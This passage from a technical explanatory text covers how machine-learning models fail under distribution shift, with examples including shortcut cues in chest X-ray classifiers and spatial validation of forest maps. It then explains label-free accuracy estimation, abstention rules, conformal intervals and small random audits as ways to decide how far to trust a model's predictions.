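If a cue works in one place but not in another, labels from both will show that it is unreliable. Developers should therefore spread their labelling budget across places and reserve some places entirely for testing. The pneumonia network scored 0.931 because a random split of X-rays from two hospitals put both hospitals in the training set and the test set.

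Pooling data can also create a shortcut that neither source contains. Within the NIH's data, the hospital can't predict pneumonia because it is the same for every patient. It became a useful cue only when Zech and colleagues added a hospital with a much higher rate of the disease. Balancing the labels across hospitals removes that cue, but differences between departments or scanners within each hospital can remain.

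Adding more environments won't expose a cue that works in all of them and fails only when the model is in use. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. X-rays of collapsed lungs therefore often show the tube, and a classifier could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It might do well at every hospital that supplied test data, then miss collapsed lungs in patients arriving in the emergency department, who don't have a tube yet.

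## Estimating the error without labels and deciding how far to act on a prediction

A model that detects chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs can pass every test at the hospitals that supplied its data, but its users need to know how often it will be wrong on other patients. Developers usually estimate this by training on a random nine tenths of the labelled cases and counting the errors on the rest. Tenfold cross-validation repeats this until every case has been tested once. This gives a good estimate for new cases from the labelled region, but it is too optimistic for the target region if the test cases resemble the training cases more closely than the target cases do.

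### Holding out the edge instead of a random sample

The difference can be large for forest maps, because neighbouring patches of forest are alike. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) used records of 11.8 million trees in central Africa to train a random forest to predict tree mass in one-kilometre squares from satellite images, climate and terrain. They tested it by random tenfold cross-validation, and again by dividing the squares into 44 geographical clusters and holding out whole clusters.

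| Test | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random squares held out | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| Whole clusters held out | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| No model, only the average of the training squares | – | 82.0 |

A third test excluded every training square within a chosen distance of the test square. R² fell from 0.50 with no gap to about 0.15 at 50 kilometres and almost zero beyond 100. A model that used only the squares' coordinates did about as well at every distance. The satellite and climate data had apparently helped the first model mainly by indicating each square's location, since the same data could locate a square to within about 25 kilometres. A common check for this problem, looking for spatial patterns in the model's errors, found nothing wrong after the random test.

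A robot with stereo labels out to 12 metres can run a similar test by training on ground within 8 metres and testing on ground from 8 to 12 metres. Suppose the error rate is 5% on held-out windows within 8 metres, 6% at 9 metres, 8% at 10 metres, 11% at 11 metres and 15% at 12 metres. The error rises faster with each metre beyond the training range. Testing on a random sample of windows from 0 to 12 metres would not reveal this rise, because the classifier would have trained on windows from every distance in the test.

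The test estimates the error only for a step as large as the one held out. If the software doesn't rescale its images, an object appears a third smaller at 12 metres than at 8, and 70% smaller at 40 metres than at 12. To test the larger change with labels from within 12 metres, the robot would have to train on ground nearer than 3.6 metres, but the LAGR system's nearest image band began at 4 metres. One could extend the error curve to 40 metres, but that is another extrapolation and needs its own justification.

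Holding out large regions can also overestimate the error, for instance if most of the places on a map lie between training sites. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) therefore calls for tests that match the area where people want predictions. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) does this by weighting the validation cases to resemble the target cases, but acknowledges that its method doesn't fully capture extrapolation when there are many input variables. The choice of test also affects comparisons between models, as in *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026).

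### Estimating accuracy from a model's confidence

Held-out regions come from the labelled data, so they may differ from the target region in unanticipated ways. Several methods therefore also use unlabelled target cases. The simplest averages the model's confidence on those cases. If a classifier gives its chosen answers an average probability of 90%, the method estimates that 90% of them are right. Neural networks are often overconfident, so this estimate tends to be too high.

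Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC). It uses labelled validation cases to choose a threshold t such that

share of validation cases with confidence below t = error rate on validation cases.

The estimate for the target region is then

target error = share of target cases with confidence below t.

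Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 validation cases, and exactly 100 of the 1,000 have a confidence below 0.7. The method therefore sets the threshold at 0.7. If 250 of 1,000 target cases fall below it, the estimated error rate is 25%. The low-confidence cases don't have to be the ones the model gets wrong, because the method only needs the number of low-confidence cases to stay equal to the number of errors in the target region.

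On standard image and text datasets, including artificially corrupted images and photographs collected in new ways, ATC's estimates were off by 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points on average. For new photographs of ImageNet's classes, the average error was 0.8 points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. The estimates were much less accurate when the target images showed subgroups absent from training, such as new kinds of animal within a known class. On four datasets of this type, one version of ATC had average errors of 6.6, 10.6, 11.4 and 18.3 points, compared with 22 to 30 points for average confidence.

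A model may be as confident about an unfamiliar subgroup as about a familiar one, and ATC then cannot detect any extra errors on the unfamiliar subgroup. *OODBench* (2026) found that two widely used vision-language models made confident false predictions on images from outside the usual distribution.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

Two models agree on a case if they make the same prediction, which anyone can check without a label. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared hundreds of neural networks and found that agreement often changes between regions in the same way as accuracy. Let Φ⁻¹ convert a share into the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. On many datasets, the pairs of models lay close to a straight line:

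Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(agreement in the labelled region) + b.

When they did, accuracy followed a line with nearly the same a and b:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy in the labelled region) + b.

A developer can therefore fit a and b to the agreement between models, then use them to estimate a model's target accuracy from its accuracy in the labelled region. For example, if a = 0.8 and b = −0.3, a model with 95% accuracy in the labelled region has a predicted target accuracy of Φ(0.8 × 1.645 − 0.3), or about 85%. The models can have different designs or be versions of one network saved at different points during training.

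On eight datasets where the line fitted well, the more accurate version of this method had an average error of 0.3 to 3.9 points. On two where it didn't, cancer tissue images from several hospitals and wildlife camera photographs, the average error was about 5 points, compared with about 12 for ATC. Users can check whether agreement lies on a line before they rely on the estimate. However, Baek and colleagues found the matching lines only for neural networks, and left the reason for the match to future research.

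The estimate can also be wrong when the line fits well, if all the models rely on the same shortcut. For example, if every pneumonia network relied on the same scanner mark, they could agree as often at a new hospital as at the old ones, and the fitted line would predict no loss of accuracy even if accuracy had fallen.

### How these estimates did in later tests

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods for estimating accuracy without labels in *ODP-Bench*, using 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they used a correlation to measure how well each method ranked the models by their true accuracy. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means that models with higher estimated accuracy tended to have lower true accuracy.

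| Test images | What changed | ATC | Agreement |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs of the same classes | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital that supplied the tissue images | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| CelebA | Only blond men, who were rare in training | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| CheXpert | Only women who were ill | 0.05 | −0.53 |

Both methods worked almost perfectly on the kinds of change used in most earlier tests, but poorly on several that matter in practice. Yu and colleagues attribute the CelebA result to a shortcut. Most blond people in the training images were women, so the models confidently classified blond men as not blond. When the researchers tested one class at a time in a dataset without such a cue, the methods did well again.

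These results weaken a more encouraging theoretical result from Garg and colleagues, who proved that in an idealized problem with two features, ATC remains accurate as a shortcut becomes less reliable. Their proof assumes that the feature that determines the label keeps the same distribution in the target region, and they showed that the estimate can be too high if that distribution narrows.

Confidence can also be misleading when one class is much more common than the others. If 95% of scans are healthy, a model that labels every scan healthy is 95% accurate but detects no disease. To address this, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, present MOVAL, a tool that adjusts the model's confidence separately for each class and can estimate the share of diseased scans the model detects. They report 43% lower estimation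 errors than earlier methods on real-world classification tasks. MOVAL learns its adjustments from labelled cases, so they have to remain valid in the target region. The tool is mainly for changes in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner.

Developers sometimes only need to choose between models, but this can be just as difficult. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) compared ways to choose a model for classifying blood cells. When the cell types were equally common, choosing by agreement fell 0.05 short of the best possible choice, while choosing by accuracy on the original images fell 0.24 short. Choosing by the entropy of the predictions found the best model in that test, but consistently failed when some cell types were much more common than others. The paper did not test agreement there, and concluded that it had no label-free method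 proven to be robust.

A model that disagrees with the others may also be the best one. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) compared how 18 models represent chest X-rays and found no significant relation between a model's similarity to the others and its accuracy. Three models developed for medical images were among both the four most accurate and the four least similar to the rest.

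*Operadic consistency* (2026) reports better results for language models. It uses the consistency of a model's answers to predict the model's accuracy on a set of questions to within about 3 points. However, the method first fits the relation between consistency and accuracy on eleven other models that have answered the same questions, which requires knowing the correct answers. It can save work when a new model arrives, but it doesn't help with questions nobody can answer.

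### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Garg and colleagues proved that, even with unlimited labelled data from the source region and unlimited inputs from the target region, an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy can be determined only if further assumptions fix p(y | x) in the target region. These failures therefore aren't just defects of particular methods.

In the earlier clinic example, 18% of patients had a fever at first, and half of those were infected. After the prevention campaign, 10.8% had a fever. Suppose a simple rule treats everyone with a fever as infected. If the infection has become rarer (label shift), the rule is wrong for 100 of 1,000 patients, of whom 99 are uninfected with a fever and one is infected without a fever. If fevers have become rarer but mean the same as before (covariate shift), half of the 108 patients with a fever are uninfected and about 11 of the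 others are infected, so the rule makes about 65 errors. The clinic would see the same fevers either way, so it cannot tell from its unlabelled data whether the error rate is 10% or 6.5%.

A bound developed by Shai Ben-David and other researchers identifies the missing information. For any model h in a chosen class of models,

target error(h) ≤ labelled-region error(h) + D + λ.

The divergence D compares how often two models disagree in each region. It is the largest difference that any pair of models in the class can produce:

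D = max |P_target(h₁ ≠ h₂) − P_labelled(h₁ ≠ h₂)|.

The last term belongs to the best joint predictor, the single model with the lowest total error across both regions:

λ = min over h of [labelled-region error(h) + target error(h)].

Developers can estimate the first term from labelled cases and D from unlabelled ones, but they can't estimate λ without target labels. λ is large if no model in the class does well in both regions, and then a low error in the labelled region is no reason to expect a low one elsewhere.

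In the earlier example of self-training, the labelled inputs formed one group around −1 (class 0) and another around 1 (class 1), and the target inputs formed groups around 1 and 3. Suppose the available models are all those that predict class 1 above some threshold. The threshold at 0 makes no errors on the labelled inputs, and D is 0.5. The same unlabelled inputs could arise in two situations with different target errors. If both classes moved right by 2, then λ, the lowest total error any one threshold can have across the labelled and target data, is 0.5. The bound is then 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, or 100%, and the true target error is 50%. If every target case instead belongs to class 1, λ is zero, the bound is 50%, and the true target error is zero.

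The bound is therefore more useful for understanding the problem than for calculating an error rate. Baek and colleagues note that bounds of this type become looser as the shift grows and don't match the patterns that occur in practice. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a different standard of comparison that gives sharper guarantees from the same kinds of data. *ODD* (2025) derives a practical bound from disagreement between models and checks how often it holds, which matters more for safety than being right on average. All of these methods still need an assumption that connects the two regions. Thresholded confidence assumes that the same confidence level keeps separating the right number of cases, agreement assumes that models don't all make the same new mistakes, and a test at the outer edge assumes that the next step resembles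 the last one.

### Refusing cases that are too unfamiliar

If a model is reliable for only part of the target region, it can abstain on the rest. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, developed a rule for this that people who make environmental maps now often use. They first put the input variables on a common scale and multiply each by its importance in the trained model. They then calculate a dissimilarity index for each new case:

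DI = distance to the nearest training case / average distance between training cases.

For instance, if the nearest training case is 2.46 away and training cases are 2.29 apart on average, the index is 1.07. To set a limit on the index, Meyer and Pebesma calculate it for every training case, comparing each case only with those outside its own cross-validation group. The limit is the value that 95% of training cases stay below. The places within this limit form the model's area of applicability, where its cross-validation error should hold on average.

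They chose the limit using 972 simulations in which they knew the true values throughout Europe. In one simulation, the typical error was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside it. The method depends on a suitable form of cross-validation. When the training sites were clustered, random cross-validation gave an error of 0.021 and an area of applicability that covered little more than the land around the clusters. Holding out whole clusters gave an error of 0.039 and a considerably larger area, in which the true error was 0.043.

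In the same simulation, Meyer and Pebesma also tested a popular alternative, which measures uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble. The spread among the predictions of the random forest's 500 trees did not match the pattern of true errors, while the dissimilarity index had a correlation of 0.71 with them. Each tree's prediction is constant past the edge of the data, so the spread between trees stays the same however far away the new case is. An ensemble's spread measures how much the prediction depends on random differences in training, and it can miss errors caused by missing data because all the members lack the same data.

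Distance from the training data also has weaknesses as a guide to error. The simulated quantity was an exact function of the inputs, so missing coverage caused most of the errors. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker relation between distance and error in harder problems. A single unusual training case can also make the whole region around it appear familiar. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes a further measure, the number of training cases within the distance limit. A variable that hardly varied in the labelled region will have little importance in the trained model, so the index may miss a change in it elsewhere. A refused loan applicant whose file matches an approved one has a dissimilarity of zero, whatever unrecorded reason led to the refusal.

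*A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that errors generally rose with dissimilarity from the training data, but in the shipping study, distance was a poor guide to the errors of tree-based models. Developers should therefore test a distance measure before using it to decide which cases to refuse. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this by ranking held-out places by their distance to the five nearest training cases, then checking whether more distant places have larger errors. It also uses test groups at increasing distances from the training data, since a measure that works near the edge of that data may fail farther out.

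Detectors that learn without labels need a separate test. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) shows that they can fail when familiar and unfamiliar cases overlap, because what they learn may be unrelated to the labels. The paper's test treats a random selection of a dataset's classes as familiar and checks whether the detector recognizes the others as new.

### Intervals that can become infinite

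Conformal prediction handles uncertainty by widening the interval around a prediction instead of withholding the prediction. Suppose a model predicts the height of a river, and we have 99 labelled cases that it was not trained on. We calculate the size of the model's error on each of these calibration cases and sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest. If a new case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so there is a 90% chance that it is no larger than the 90th error on the list. If that 90th error is 40 centimetres, the interval is the prediction plus or minus 40 centimetres. This works for any model, however inaccurate, because larger calibration errors produce wider intervals.

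The guarantee fails if the new case comes from a different distribution. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), by Ryan Tibshirani and others, restores it with the importance weights from the second section. Each calibration case gets the weight wᵢ, and the new case gets the weight w for its own input. The method treats the new case's error as infinite, because nobody knows it yet. The half-width of the interval is then the smallest error q for which

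(total weight of calibration cases with errors up to q) / (Σwᵢ + w) ≥ 90%.

Suppose the weights of the 99 calibration cases add up to 99. If the new case has a weight of 5, the total is 104, and q is the error at which the running total reaches 93.6. If the new case has a weight of 12, the total is 111, and the running total would have to reach 99.9. The calibration weights add up to only 99, so the interval is infinite. In a region without overlap, the correct weight is infinite, so every interval is too.

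Users may not get an infinite interval even when it is the right answer, because the guarantee requires the correct weights and developers usually have to estimate them. A classifier trained to separate labelled from target inputs may return a probability of 0.98 for a case that no labelled case resembles, which gives a finite weight and an interval that wrongly suggests the prediction is reliable. The theorem, as *KMM-CP* (2026) states it, also requires covariate shift and overlap, so changes in the meaning of the inputs can make the intervals wrong without making them wider.

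Even when all the conditions hold, the 90% is an average over all cases. Intervals can reach it by containing the true value for 95% of common cases but only 45% of cases in a rare group that makes up a tenth of the total. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) extends the guarantee from a single shift to every shift in a set that the developer specifies.

### Checking a random sample from the target region

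If anyone can label target cases at all, a few random ones provide evidence that doesn't depend on the type of shift. Suppose a model's true error rate is p. The chance that n random cases contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If 300 audited cases contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.0% at 95% confidence. With 100 cases, it is 3.0%. If the true error rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no errors would be less than 5%. A single error among the 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6%.

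Garg and colleagues call labelling target cases the straightforward approach, but consider it too expensive and slow for many uses. It is often worth the expense, because even a small audit has a known margin of error. If the true accuracy is 80%, the estimate from 100 random target cases will be within about 8 points of it 95% of the time, whatever the shift. ATC's estimates were off by an average of 18 points on one of the datasets with new subgroups, and nothing in the unlabelled data revealed the error. Label-free estimates can be more precise than a small audit when the shift is mild, but finding out whether it is mild requires checking some labels. An audit would need about 1,000 labels to match an average error of 1 point.

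An audit's accuracy depends on its sample and its labels. The cases must be drawn at random from those the model will be used on. Cases where several models disagree are useful for choosing between them, but they give a distorted error rate. The labels have to be more accurate than the model, since an expert who is wrong 2% of the time can't establish an error rate of 1%. The measured error rate also applies only while conditions stay the same.

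Small groups need separate samples. If 5% of patients have a rare condition, an audit of 300 patients will include about 15 who have it. Even if the predictor makes no errors on those 15, the upper limit on its error rate for that group is still 18%.

Sometimes nobody can supply labels to check a prediction against, as with a storm stronger than any on record or a question no expert can answer. The only evidence of the prediction's accuracy is then knowledge of the process and tests at the outer edge of the data, which is a reason to rely less on the prediction.

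### Matching the action to the cost of an error

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what the prediction is used for. Suppose a company can send each case to a human reviewer for €20, and a wrong automatic decision costs €1,000 on average. If the reviewer is always right, acting automatically is cheaper when the error rate is below 20/1,000 = 2%. If the reviewer is wrong 1% of the time, a review costs €30 on average, including the cost of mistakes, and the limit rises to 3%. With the 2% limit, finding no errors in an audit of 100 cases isn't enough to justify automatic decisions, but finding none in 300 is.

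This suggests the following procedure:

1. Estimate the cost of a wrong decision and the cost of the alternative, such as a review or a slower speed. Their ratio gives the highest acceptable error rate.
2. Hold out the outer edge of the labelled region and plot the error against distance. If the error passes the acceptable rate before the edge of the data, don't extrapolate with this model.
3. Choose a rule for refusing unfamiliar cases, and check on held-out regions that the refused cases have more errors than the accepted ones.
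4. Run the model on target cases without acting on its predictions, and label a random sample of the cases it accepts.
5. Let the model act on its own only if the upper limit from this audit is below the acceptable rate. Otherwise, give it a use in which errors cost less.
6. Keep auditing a small random share of cases, including refused ones, and return to step 2 when the inputs, the sensors or the model change.

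| Use of the prediction | What an error costs | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Warn a person | An unnecessary check, or a hazard the person must notice unaided | Better results than chance in held-out regions |
| Slow down | Lost time, if a trusted sensor can still catch what the model misses | An error curve, and proof that the trusted sensor works at the chosen speed |
| Defer to a person | The person's time | A refusal rule that picks out cases with more errors |
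| Act alone | The full cost of a wrong decision | An audit whose upper limit is below the acceptable rate |

Stanley's camera belonged in the second row because it could change only the vehicle's speed limit, while the lasers handled obstacles. Warnings are usually the safest use, but they can cause harm if people expect them and stop looking for hazards themselves.

When errors are very expensive, no practical audit is large enough to show that the error rate is acceptable. If a wrong decision costs €1 million and the alternative to acting on the prediction costs €20, the acceptable error rate is 0.002%, and an audit would need about 150,000 cases with no errors to establish it. The prediction then needs a separate safeguard, such as the short-range stereo system that kept the LAGR robots from hitting obstacles.

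Another option is to extend the model's use in small steps. A lender can approve some applicants just below its old threshold, wait to see whether they repay, and use the results to decide on the next group. Each step adds labels further out, so the model never has to extrapolate far. This works if the first errors are tolerable and the outcomes arrive quickly. Engineers designing a flood wall can't wait for a series of slightly larger floods, so they have to build for the upper end of a predicted range that they can't check.
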